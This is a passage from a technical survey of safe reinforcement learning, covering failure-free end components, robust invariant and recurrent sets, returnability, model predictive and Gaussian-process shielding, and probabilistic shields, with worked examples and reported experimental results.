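Schmalz and Jain report that the backward search for the winning region is unusable in practice because there are often too many unsafe states to work through. TarjanSafe, an earlier algorithm, searches forward from a single state for a policy whose paths all enter loops without reaching a failure. At best, it examines only the few states that the policy visits. If the paths branch and rejoin, it may examine the same states repeatedly. Schmalz and Jain construct problems with d layers and 2d + 2 states in which it has to follow 2^d paths, so 30 layers give 62 states and over a billion paths. Their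 own algorithm, iPI, starts with some policy, checks whether it is safe, and changes it only where the check finds an unsafe state. It is as fast as TarjanSafe in the best case, and its worst-case time grows only polynomially.

All of these algorithms require the set of possible transitions, but an agent that learns from data cannot easily distinguish an impossible transition from a very unlikely one.

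### Tasks that end

Many tasks end, such as when a robot delivers a parcel and switches itself off. Schmalz and Jain give these tasks recurrent behaviour by adding an action to each terminal state that leads back to the same state. Stopping is then a cycle of length one, and a safe stop state is a failure-free end component.

The stop has to be safe. A drone that cuts its motors in mid-air ends its task but still crashes. If the model includes an "off" state that no accident can follow, every algorithm that uses the model will treat switching off as perfectly safe, wherever the drone is.

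A time limit can be modelled in the same way by adding a clock and a "finished" state that the agent enters when time runs out. With a limit of 100 steps, the robot that crosses on every trip has a 51% chance of ending in that state. The theorem still holds, but the end component is the "finished" state, which only marks the end of the experiment and doesn't show what would happen if the robot kept running.

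### Policies with memory

The theorem requires only that the same pairs of state and action recur, in any order. The agent need not behave the same way each time it visits a state. Suppose the robot could also wait at the base, and waited one step before its first trip, two before its second, and so on, always turning back in the corridor. Its behaviour would have no fixed period, but it would still use the same three pairs infinitely often, and these form an end component.

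An agent with memory can also take risks less and less often. Suppose the robot crosses the ledge on its kth trip with probability 1/k², and otherwise turns back. The expected number of crossings is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so with probability 1 the robot eventually stops crossing and stays in the base and the corridor. Its probability of ever falling is 0.033. If it crosses with probability 1/k instead, the sum is infinite. This robot has a 75% chance of surviving its first million trips, but it is certain to fall eventually. Both cases are consistent with the theorem, since neither robot can keep crossing forever and survive.

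The theorem holds whatever the agent remembers, but the states must contain everything the safety rule depends on. If the states are only positions, circling under water forever looks like a failure-free end component, even though the submarine has to keep surfacing. If the states also include the counter, every failure-free end component must contain a visit to the surface.

### Infinitely many states or actions

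The theorem depends on finiteness. A simple exception is an agent that walks away from a cliff edge on an endless plain, one metre per step. It stays safe forever but never visits the same place twice, so it has no recurrent behaviour. It still stays within an invariant set, which is everywhere on the plain away from the edge.

A second exception does not even have an invariant set. A gambler bets one coin at a time and wins each bet with probability 0.6. Kiefer and colleagues use this game in their 2017 paper as an example where ruin is possible but not certain from every positive level of wealth. The probability of ever going broke from i coins is (2/3)^i, so a gambler with 10 coins has about a 98.3% chance of staying solvent forever. The gambler's wealth tends to grow, and as it does, the remaining risk shrinks fast enough to keep the total risk small.

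That drift is impossible in a finite MDP because the agent must visit some state infinitely often, as Kiefer and colleagues note in their 2020 paper. If the casino caps the gambler's wealth at 20 coins by confiscating any winnings above that, the theorem applies and ruin becomes certain. Starting with 10 coins, ruin takes about 49,000 bets on average. An agent can therefore be safe in a model with an unlimited quantity but not in the real system, where the tank or account is finite.

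With infinitely many actions, an agent can sometimes keep its total risk of failure low without a failure-free end component, even when there are very few states. In another example from the 2017 paper, the agent keeps returning to one state, where it chooses a number i and then fails with a probability that shrinks towards zero as i grows. Every choice carries some risk, so there is no failure-free end component. But the agent can choose a larger number on each visit. If the risks are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the probability of ever failing is at most one half, and the agent can make it as small as it likes by starting with a larger number. Kiefer and colleagues prove that this requires unlimited memory. If the agent has finite memory, its risk between visits never falls below some positive minimum, so it is certain to fail eventually.

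The ledge example would have the same problem if the robot could set its speed freely and crossed more slowly each time, halving its risk of falling from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on. It would cross forever with at least a 98% chance of never falling. Step 2 of the proof fails here because no single action recurs.

### Continuous systems

A moving vehicle has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, so the finite theorem does not cover it. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a counterpart for systems whose next state is

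x(j+1) = f(x(j), d(j))

where d(j) is a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind, drawn independently at each step. The model leaves no actions to choose, so any controller must already be part of f. The theorem concerns robust invariant sets, which the system never leaves whatever the disturbances are. It states that some starting state has a positive chance of staying in the safe region forever if and only if the safe region contains a nonempty, compact robust invariant set.

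The theorem assumes that the safe region is compact, which for ordinary coordinates means that it is bounded and includes its boundary. The function f must be known and continuous. The disturbances must come from a known compact set and have full support on it, which means that every neighbourhood of every disturbance in the set has positive probability.

A system that starts in a robust invariant set inside the safe region stays safe forever, which proves one direction. For the other direction, let V(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from x, and suppose V(x) > 0 for some x.

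1. Because the safe region is compact and f is continuous, V has a highest value m in the region, and at least one state attains it.
2. V(x) is the average of V over the possible next states, where states outside the safe region count as zero. If V(x) = m, the average equals the maximum, so the next state also has the value m with probability 1. The set S of states with value m is therefore one that the system, with probability 1, never leaves.
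3. A system that never leaves S never leaves the safe region, so m must be 1.
4. Suppose some disturbance could still push the system out of S. By continuity, all sufficiently similar disturbances would push it out too, and by full support these have a positive probability. That contradicts step 2, so no disturbance can do it.

Wu and colleagues note that Ilya Tkachev and Alessandro Abate had already proved the "probability 1" version in 2014. The new part is step 4, which matters in practice because a designer can compute a robust invariant set without knowing how likely each disturbance is.

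The gambler example shows why compactness is needed. The probability of staying solvent, 1 − (2/3)^i, approaches 1 as wealth grows but has no maximum, so the argument fails at step 1. Full support is needed because the designer might allow for gusts of up to 100 km/h in a place where they never exceed 60, and the vehicle could then be perfectly safe even though no robust invariant set exists. If the model adds unbounded Gaussian noise to the state, every state in a bounded safe region has at least some fixed chance of leaving it at the next step, so failure is certain in the long run. A designer who wants a guarantee for all time therefore has to assume bounded disturbances.

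### Certifying safety in two parts

The theorem lets Wu and colleagues split an infinite problem into two finite ones. They need to find a robust invariant set and show that the system probably reaches it without leaving the safe region first.

The first part is to find a function v that is negative everywhere outside the safe region and satisfies v(f(x, d)) ≥ γ v(x) for every safe state x and every disturbance d. Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, not a reward discount. If v is at least zero now, it is also at least zero at the next step, so the states with v ≥ 0 form a robust invariant set.

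The second part uses a function h that is zero or negative outside the safe region and grows by a factor of at least γ, now above 1, at every step until the system reaches the invariant set. Because h cannot exceed some limit H outside the invariant set, a system that starts with h at β or more must reach the set within K = ⌊log(H/β) / log γ⌋ + 1 steps.

Demanding this growth for every possible disturbance is often too strict. Wu and colleagues therefore check it only for M sampled disturbances, with

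M ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + m)

where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in h. With confidence 1 − δ over the samples, each step then produces the required growth with probability at least 1 − ε. The probability of reaching the invariant set, and so of staying safe forever, is at least (1 − ε)^K. This is a PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct"), because it holds with a stated confidence over the data. For a polynomial with 15 coefficients, ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001, it takes about 1,500 samples.

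The exponent K counts only the steps before arrival. In the ledge example, a robot that starts on the ledge and then always turns back takes one risky step, so the bound is 0.98¹, however long it runs afterwards.

In their first example, the state is a point in a disc of radius 1. Each step multiplies its distance r from the centre by 0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d, where the disturbance d lies between −1 and 1. In the worst case, d = 1, the factor is 0.9 + r², so the point can be pushed outwards whenever r² exceeds 0.1. The largest robust invariant set is therefore a smaller disc with 10% of the area, and a worst-case version of the second part could not add anything to it. With ε = 0.03, the sampled version certified about 87% of the full disc. The certified probability of staying safe forever was 0.97 for states within one step of the invariant set, 0.86 for five steps and 0.63 for fifteen. For one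 starting point it was 0.94. A finite-horizon method by Wu and other colleagues gives a bound of 0.97 to the power of the number of steps, which is below 0.05 after 100 steps.

These figures are very conservative. In this example d has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Even a point on the rim of the disc leaves it at the next step only if d exceeds 0.357, which has a probability of about one in ten million. The certificate must also hold for much worse distributions that are consistent with the samples.

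In all nine systems that Wu and colleagues tested, the region with a certified safety probability of at least 0.8 was larger than the region that either worst-case method could certify. The certified share was smallest in a six-dimensional system, where it rose from 6.5% to 19%. It reached 73% when the required probability was lowered to 0.5.

The method does not need the largest invariant set. In a predator-prey model, Wu and colleagues first used an invariant set that covered 66% of the safe region, and the method certified 94%. With a set that covered only 12%, it still certified 89%. However, a smaller set can take longer to reach, which weakens the bound.

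## Keeping a way back to safe states

A system that reaches a robust invariant set stays safe from then on, so an agent can stay safe by always keeping a route to such a set. Before each action, the agent checks whether it could still return afterwards to states it already knows are safe. If it could not, it rejects the action, even if the action looks harmless in itself. This requirement, called returnability, suits an agent that is still learning because the agent can start from a few states that an engineer has checked and does not need to know in advance where all the dangers are.

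### Getting home with a stated probability

Most exploration algorithms send the agent towards states it has rarely visited. Their guarantees assume that the MDP is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that few physical systems satisfy this assumption. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot fly back. They restrict the agent to policies that will probably leave it able to return to its starting state.

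The agent does not know the transition probabilities. It has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the MDPs that the environment might be. It leaves a home state with an outbound policy and explores until a recall time T, when it switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies

P(the agent reaches home after the recall) ≥ δ

where the probability averages over the belief, the recall time and the random transitions. The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, so T behaves like the random clock behind the discounted failure cost J, and the definition has the same weakness as a limit on J. With γ = 0.99 and the base as home, the robot that crosses the ledge on 1% of its trips passes at a safety level of 0.98.

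The definition applies to whole policies because a list of safe states and actions would not account for repetition. Crossing the ledge once carries a 2% risk and crossing it forever carries a 100% risk, although the state and action are the same. The definition also requires one return policy for the whole belief. If every possible MDP contains a way home, but it leads left in half of them and right in the other half, an agent that cannot tell which MDP it is in may still fail to get home.

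Averaging the possible MDPs into one also fails, because it can overstate the robot's chance of getting home. Suppose the only way home leads through a gate that has a 0.8 probability of being always open and is otherwise always shut. The robot gets home with probability 0.8. In the averaged MDP, however, each attempt at the gate succeeds with probability 0.8, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get home eventually.

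Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel prove the NP-hardness by encoding the logic problem 3SAT as an MDP. In 3SAT, each clause of a formula offers three alternatives, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one alternative true in every clause. In the MDP, the robot's way home has one stage per clause, and the robot, which does not know the truth values, can pass a stage only through a true alternative. It has some chance of getting home exactly when the formula has a solution, so a method that could always tell whether the robot may leave home would also solve 3SAT.

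Their algorithm therefore solves a stricter problem. It plans in the averaged MDP but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain action:

σ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of E[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ]

Here P is the uncertain transition probability and p is its average under the belief. The penalty is zero where the agent knows the transition probabilities. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the value of the penalised MDP never exceeds the true probability of getting home. At the gate, the penalty σ is −0.32, so the certified probability v satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32, which gives v = 0.6. The true probability is 0.8, so the bound puts the risk of not getting home at 0.4, twice the true risk of 0.2.

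The algorithm first finds the policy with the highest certified probability of returning from each state by solving an ordinary MDP. It then looks for the outbound policy that explores most while keeping the certified probability of return at δ or above. This is a constrained MDP, which linear programming can solve. The agent takes one action, updates its belief and plans again.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on terrain data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. Their simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter craters it could not leave. They measured exploration by the fall in the entropy of the rover's height map, a measure of its uncertainty. After 15,000 steps, entropy had fallen by 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, by 12,660 at 0.90 and by 35,975 at 0.70. A rover without the constraint soon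 got stuck in a crater and reduced entropy by only 3,214. A rover that used the averaged MDP without penalties did as badly, even at a safety level of 0.98.

The safety level applies to each new plan, because the algorithm makes the rover's current position its new home at every step. Over thousands of plans, the total risk can be much larger than 2%.

### Expanding a safe set

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) studies an agent that knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. A state s is safe if its unknown safety value r(s) is at least a threshold h. The agent can take noisy measurements of r in the states it visits.

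The agent judges a state before visiting it by using a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar states tend to have similar values. From measurements at a few states, the process gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every other state, with larger standard deviations far from the data. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the estimate gives a cautious lower bound l(s).

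The agent starts with a small set of states that it knows to be safe. It adds a new state s if s meets all of these conditions:

- **Safety:** for some state s′ in the set, l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h, where d is distance and L is the fastest rate at which r can change with distance.
- **Reach:** one action leads from the set to s.
- **Return:** some path leads from s back to the set, and every state on it meets the safety condition.

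For example, if h = 0, L = 1 per metre and l(s′) = 3, every state within 3 metres of s′ meets the safety condition. The agent then picks the state it is least certain about from those in its set where a favourable measurement could make new states eligible. It travels there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and recomputes the set.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state. After finitely many measurements, the set of states it treats as safe also contains every state that an agent could safely reach if it knew the safety function r only to within a chosen accuracy ε.

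They tested the rule on a 120 by 70 metre area in the same part of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. In 525 iterations, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and never attempted an unsafe slope. Without the return condition, it soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. With the return condition but not the safety condition, it drove over the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe action. A rover that met both conditions but measured wherever it was most uncertain stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

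The experiment used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. Their width depends on a parameter β, whose formula gives values well into the thousands for δ = 0.05. Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, aiming for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. The theorem's value would have made the rover's exploration far more conservative.

### Simulating the backup policy

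Planning a way back across a whole map is impractical for a robot with many continuous positions and speeds. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, checks only the action that the task policy proposes. The method needs an exact, deterministic model, a backup policy and an invariant set in which the backup policy keeps the robot safe. At every step, the shield does the following:

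1. It simulates the proposed action.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation enters the invariant set without first leaving the safe region, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it carries out the backup policy's action.

Suppose a cart stands 12 metres from a wall. At each step, it can raise or lower its speed by 1 metre per step, and then it moves. The task policy always accelerates and the backup policy always brakes. The invariant set consists of the states in which the cart is stationary and has not reached the wall.

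| Proposed speed | Distance to the wall after the move | Further distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | Permit |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | Permit |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | Permit |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | Brake instead |

When the shield blocks a speed of 4, the cart is 6 metres from the wall and needs only 3 metres to stop. The shield verified this one step earlier, when it allowed a speed of 3.

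The general proof is by induction. A state is recoverable if the backup policy takes the robot safely from it to the invariant set within N steps. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the check succeeds, the simulation has confirmed that the proposed action leads to another recoverable state. If the check fails, the robot takes the backup policy's action, which is the next step of a recovery known to work, so the next state is recoverable too. A robot that starts in the invariant set therefore visits only recoverable states, all of which are safe.

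The proof holds for any task policy, even an untrained neural network. The shield can also reject an action if checking it takes too long, because the backup policy remains available. Reinforcement learning can even train the part of the backup policy that steers the robot towards the invariant set. If that part performs poorly, more simulations fail and the robot gets less done, but it stays safe.

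Bastani tested the method on a cart that moves to the right while balancing a pole, which may lean by at most 0.15 radians. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the unshielded policy was always safe and travelled farther than the shielded one. In runs of 1,000 steps, its safety fell to almost zero, while the shielded policy remained perfectly safe. A shield that could only hold the cart inside the invariant set was equally safe, but the cart hardly moved.

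### Recurrent sets

Model predictive shielding depends on an invariant set, which can be hard to compute. Recurrence is a weaker requirement, because a trajectory may leave the set as long as it comes back. Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions*, call a compact set control τ-recurrent if, from every state in the set, some control signal keeps returning the system to the set, with gaps of at most τ between visits. For the submarine with the 30-step limit under water, the surface is recurrent with τ = 30 but not invariant.

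A barrier function h describes such a set with a number that is at least zero inside and negative outside. An ordinary control barrier function limits how fast h may fall at every instant, which makes the set invariant. For a recurrent control barrier function, h only has to be high enough at one moment in each window of length τ. For some c > 0 and every state x with h(x) ≥ −c, there must be a control signal such that

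max over 0 < t ≤ τ of e^(ρt) · h(x(t)) ≥ h(x)

where x(t) is the state after time t and ρ is a positive rate that may depend on h(x(t)). If x is in the set, the right-hand side is at least zero, so h(x(t)) is at least zero at some moment and the system is back in the set. The same argument then applies from there. If x is outside, h must rise at some moment, which brings the system closer to the set when h measures distance. Liu and Mallada prove that, if a suitable ordinary barrier function exists, the signed distance to the edge of a suitable set satisfies the condition for large enough τ. The designer then has to find only a set and not a function.

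Recurrence is easier than invariance to certify from simulated trajectories. A set is invariant only if every trajectory that starts in it stays inside at every instant. A trajectory that starts at the edge has no margin, so simulating it reveals little about nearby trajectories. Recurrence only requires trajectories to return to the set, so it is enough for a simulated trajectory to be well inside at one later moment. Two trajectories that start within a distance r and use the same control are at most r · e^(Lt) apart after time t, where L limits how fast they separate. With r = 0.1 and L = 1, if a simulated trajectory is more than 0.27 inside the set after one second, every trajectory that starts within 0.1 of it and uses the same control is also back inside. (The barrier condition requires a somewhat larger margin.) A finite number of simulations can therefore cover a whole region.

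The simulations can also be short. For systems without a control input, Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada (2026) prove in *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* that a compact set is τ-recurrent if every trajectory starting in it returns to it within time τ. Each return is a new starting point, so no simulation has to run longer than τ.

A system can leave a set of safe states and later return, but enter the unsafe region in between. Liu and Mallada add the condition that, from every state in the set, at least one control must avoid the unsafe region for time τ. This does not guarantee that every control that keeps returning to the set is safe, although they state that it does. For example, a drone beside a no-fly zone can hover where it is, so its state meets the condition. A control that sends the drone through the zone and back within τ also keeps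 returning to the set. The designer can prevent this by requiring a single control that both returns to the set and avoids the unsafe region on the way. The problem does not arise if failure is permanent, because a system that has failed can never return.

Another remedy is to keep the set far from danger. Siegelmann and colleagues prove that within time τ a trajectory gets no farther from the set than F · (e^(Lτ) − 1) / L, where F is the system's highest speed in the set. With F = 1 and L = 1, this bound is 0.11 for τ = 0.1, 1.7 for τ = 1 and 19 for τ = 3.

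Liu and Mallada tested their method on one simulated problem, in which an aircraft has to avoid another that flies at the same speed. The state consists of their relative position and heading. The algorithm divides this three-dimensional space into cells and simulates 3,000 one-second control signals from each. It splits each undecided cell into 27 smaller ones and counts cells that are still undecided at the finest resolution as unsafe. Liu and Mallada compared their method with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid.

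| Finest resolution | 1.111 | 0.370 | 0.123 | 0.041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe volume found, Hamilton-Jacobi | 51% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Unsafe volume found, recurrent set | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time, Hamilton-Jacobi (seconds) | 0.02 | 0.19 | 2.33 | 83.73 |
| Time, recurrent set (seconds) | 0.13 | 0.61 | 3.19 | 19.75 |

The finest Hamilton-Jacobi result served as the reference, so it scores 100% by definition. The recurrent method found all of the unsafe volume even with coarse cells, but so would a method that declared every state unsafe. Liu and Mallada found that with a smaller τ the method wrongly rejects fewer safe states, but computing time grows roughly exponentially. More dimensions would also require more computation, because each split divides a cell into thirds along every axis, which produces 177,147 cells in 11 dimensions.

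### A recovery shield with a learned model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends model predictive shielding to systems whose dynamics the agent has to learn. Bounded random disturbances affect the system, and its sensors add Gaussian noise of a known size. An engineer must still supply a linear backup policy and an invariant set, which the system never leaves under that policy. The agent starts inside this set.

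For each coordinate of the state, a Gaussian process predicts how much the coordinate will change in one step. The variance of the prediction reflects both random disturbances and lack of data. After the first simulated step, the state is itself uncertain, so the next prediction has to average over many possible states. The exact distribution would be too complicated to compute. The shield replaces it with a Gaussian distribution that has the same mean and covariance, and repeats this for N steps of the backup policy. The result is a mean μ(t) and a covariance matrix Σ(t) for each step, which define an ellipsoid of likely states:

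E(t) = { x : (x − μ(t))ᵀ Σ(t)⁻¹ (x − μ(t)) ≤ z² }

The number z depends on the tolerated risk εₜ. A standard normal variable is below z with probability 1 − εₜ, so εₜ = 0.0001 gives z = 3.72.

The agent may follow the task policy if all the ellipsoids lie inside the safe region and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. Each check needs only one calculation, even for very small risks. A shield that relied on random simulations would need about 46,000 simulations per check to show with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 0.0001.

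If the tolerated risks εₜ sum to ε over T steps, the agent stays safe for those T steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof follows the induction for model predictive shielding, except that each recovery works only with probability 1 − εₜ. For an unlimited horizon, the tolerated risks have to shrink over time, for example as εₜ = ε / (π²(t + 1)²), which sums to less than ε.

The sum can be very pessimistic because it adds the tolerance at every step, whether or not the agent takes a risk. With a constant tolerance of 0.02, the bound on the ledge robot's failure probability reaches 1 after 50 steps. By then, a robot that crosses on every trip has made 16 crossings, and the probability that it has fallen is 0.28.

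To prove the bound, Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the unknown dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, which limits how sharply the dynamics can change from one state to the next. They also assume that the Gaussian processes are well calibrated, so that their errors stay within the stated uncertainty, and that the true distributions are close to Gaussian.

Even then, the ellipsoids are too small for a strict proof. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid with z = 3.72 contains 99.2% of a Gaussian distribution, not 99.99%. That z is right for one flat boundary at one step, but a recovery has to stay within every boundary for up to N steps.

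The task policy trains on short simulated trajectories inside the learned model, where failures do no harm. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the result with Bastani's method (MPS) and a later extension of it (DMPS), both of which had exact dynamics and no noise. They also compared it with CPO and PPO-Lag, two common algorithms for constrained MDPs, which had neither a model nor a backup policy. The table gives the average return over five runs at the end of training, with the safety probabilities of CPO and PPO-Lag in brackets. All three shields had a measured safety probability of 1 on every task.

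| Task | Gaussian-process shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag | Lower bound for the Gaussian-process shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 (1.00) | 188 (0.91) | 0.98 |
| Cart-pole, moving | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152 (0.98) | 171 (0.81) | 0.98 |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.88) | 0.90 |
| Obstacle 1 | 32.2 | 8.3 | 32.7 | 32.5 (1.00) | 32.9 (1.00) | 0.98 |
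| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (0.94) | 34.2 (0.00) | 0.98 |
| Obstacle 3 | 4.7 | −0.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 (0.90) | 33.4 (0.15) | 0.98 |
| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (0.92) | 33.4 (0.00) | 0.98 |
| Road, one dimension | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (0.97) | 22.9 (0.00) | 0.99 |
| Road, two dimensions | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 (0.97) | 24.1 (0.07) | 0.99 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (0.98) | 624 (0.00) | 0.90 |

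Among the methods with perfect measured safety, the Gaussian-process shield had the highest return, or tied for it, on seven of the ten tasks. Some of its leads are well within the noise, as on the second obstacle task, where the standard errors were 5.8 for the Gaussian-process shield and 13.9 for DMPS. On the moving cart-pole, all three shields had less than half the return of CPO, which was safe 98% of the time.

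The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with an 11-dimensional state. Its shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted and the perfect score came entirely from the backup policy. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends critically on a good backup policy and a large enough invariant set.

The stated tolerance behind the lower bounds is 0.00001 per step, but most of the bounds are consistent with 0.0001, which adds up to 0.02 over the 200 steps of a cart-pole run. More seriously, the shielded agent violated its constraints early in training, before the Gaussian processes were well calibrated. The theorem does not cover this period, when an agent learning on a real machine most needs protection.

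### Useful actions that cannot be undone

Returnability, taken literally, forbids every irreversible action, but many tasks require such actions. A drone cannot take back a parcel it has delivered, and a vehicle that burns fuel never returns to a state with a full tank. The robot that arrives in a van and cannot get back in would have to stay in the van, even though the base and the corridor are safe.

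Moldovan and Abbeel agree that guaranteed return is too strict a requirement, because an unlucky sequence of events can almost always break a physical system. They instead let the designer choose δ, the minimum probability of return. In their Mars example, lowering δ from 0.98 to 0.70 increased the information gained almost fivefold. But δ limits only the probability of return, so a crater that wrecks the rover and a valley that it can't leave but where it could work safely for years count as equally bad.

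A better reply is to change where the agent must be able to go. Bastani's method requires the robot to be able to reach some safe resting state, which need not be where it started. A drone may deliver its parcel if it can land afterwards, and a car may enter a one-way street if it can still stop. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework can likewise limit the probability of leaving a chosen safe set instead of requiring a return home. In a finite MDP, if the destination can be any failure-free end component, the requirement rules out no action that a fully cautious agent would take, because any action that leaves the agent unsure of reaching such a component carries some risk of failure whatever the agent does next.

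In practice, the agent knows only some of the safe places. Under Turchetta and colleagues' rule, a rover never enters a valley it cannot climb out of, even if its measurements from the rim show that the valley floor is flat and safe. The rover could enter under a rule that accepted the valley floor as a new safe place to stay.

There is still a good reason to require a way home while the agent is learning: an agent that gets stuck stops exploring. In Moldovan and Abbeel's randomly generated grid worlds, the agent uncovered more of the map with the safety constraint than without it. This argument weakens as exploration nears its end. A rover that has surveyed everything else loses little by making its last trip one-way, provided it can stop safely at the bottom.

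## Shields that allow a limited probability of failure

A one-way trip or a few crossings of the ledge can be worth a small risk, but the classical shield forbids both, however unlikely failure is. We assume here that the designer knows all the transition probabilities, so the only question is which risks the shield should allow.

A shield that blocks every risk can leave an agent with almost no permitted actions. If the ledge robot's battery had a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding at each step, the winning region would be empty and the classical shield would permit no actions. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested the classical shield on an agent in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit. The agent had learned only to maximise reward, and the shield accepted 2% of the actions the agent proposed.

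### Comparing an action with the safest alternative

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, judge an action by how much riskier it is than the best alternative. The risk of an action is the probability of failure if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible. Their δ-shield allows an action if

δ · (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action

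where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the agent may take only the safest actions, with δ = 0.5 it may take actions up to twice as risky, and with δ = 0 it may do anything. The safest action always passes the test, so the agent never gets stuck, even in a state where every action is dangerous.

On the ledge, the safest action is to hurry, which has a risk of 0.02. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 therefore allows risks up to 0.04 and blocks climbing, which has a risk of 1. In the corridor, however, turning back has a risk of zero, so the δ-shield blocks going on for every δ above zero. The δ-shield is thus as strict as the classical shield wherever a risk-free action exists. Heck and colleagues observed this in all four of their test environments, so they also tested an additive version, which limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest available risk instead of their ratio.

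Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They first learned from observation how the ghosts tend to move. The dots do not affect safety, so the shield's model leaves them out, which cuts the number of states in one maze from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². The shield considers only failures within the next ten steps, because over an unlimited horizon the probability of failure is often 1 whatever the agent does, and errors in the ghost model add up.

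| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without a shield | Games won with the δ-shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

These figures cover the 300 games in which the agent was learning. In the largest maze, the shield still raised the average score from −129 to 340. But several ghosts can slowly encircle the player, and a shield that checks ten steps ahead detects this too late to prevent it.

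### Why small risks add up

Suppose a shield allows the ledge robot any action with a risk of at most 0.02. Continuing from the corridor meets this limit on every lap, because the robot could always hurry across once and then turn back on all later laps. The shield therefore lets the robot cross on every lap, and a robot that does so falls within 100 laps with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87.

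The test goes wrong because it assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield then allows less safe actions. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the safety rule with high probability. They consider assuming the worst possible behaviour afterwards instead, but warn that this may be too restrictive and can leave the agent with no permitted action. This would happen in the ledge example, where every action would have a risk of 1 because the robot could always climb into the trap on a later lap.

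A shield that enforces a limit on total risk generally needs memory. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent passes three points in turn. At each of the first two, it can choose a risky action, which fails with probability 0.1, or a harmless one. At the third, it faces an unavoidable 0.1 risk. The total failure probability is 0.1 with no optional risks, 0.19 with one and 0.271 with both. If the limit is 0.2, the agent may take the second risk only if it declined the first, so a shield that uses only the current state cannot apply this rule. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both risks.

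Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit and any δ strictly between 0 and 1, a δ-shield can be too permissive or too strict. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and δ = 0.5. If the safest action has a risk of 0.1 and another has 0.14, the shield permits the second action, after which the agent cannot keep its total risk within the limit. If the safest action has a risk of zero and the other has 0.1, the shield blocks the second action, even though every policy meets the limit.

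### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The classical shield makes every agent safe and never interferes with one that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that, for a failure limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both.

Their example amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent into a left or right room. Each room has two buttons, one harmless and one that always causes failure. The limit on the failure probability is 0.5.

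| Policy | Left room | Right room | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful button | harmless button | 0.5 |
| B | harmless button | harmful button | 0.5 |
| C | harmful button | harmful button | 1 |

Policies A and B meet the limit. A shield that interferes with neither must allow the harmful button in both rooms, because A uses it in the left room and B uses it in the right. The shield therefore also allows policy C, which is certain to fail. The same argument applies to other limits. For a limit of 0.1, for example, the agent could face the coin toss with probability 0.2 and otherwise be safe.

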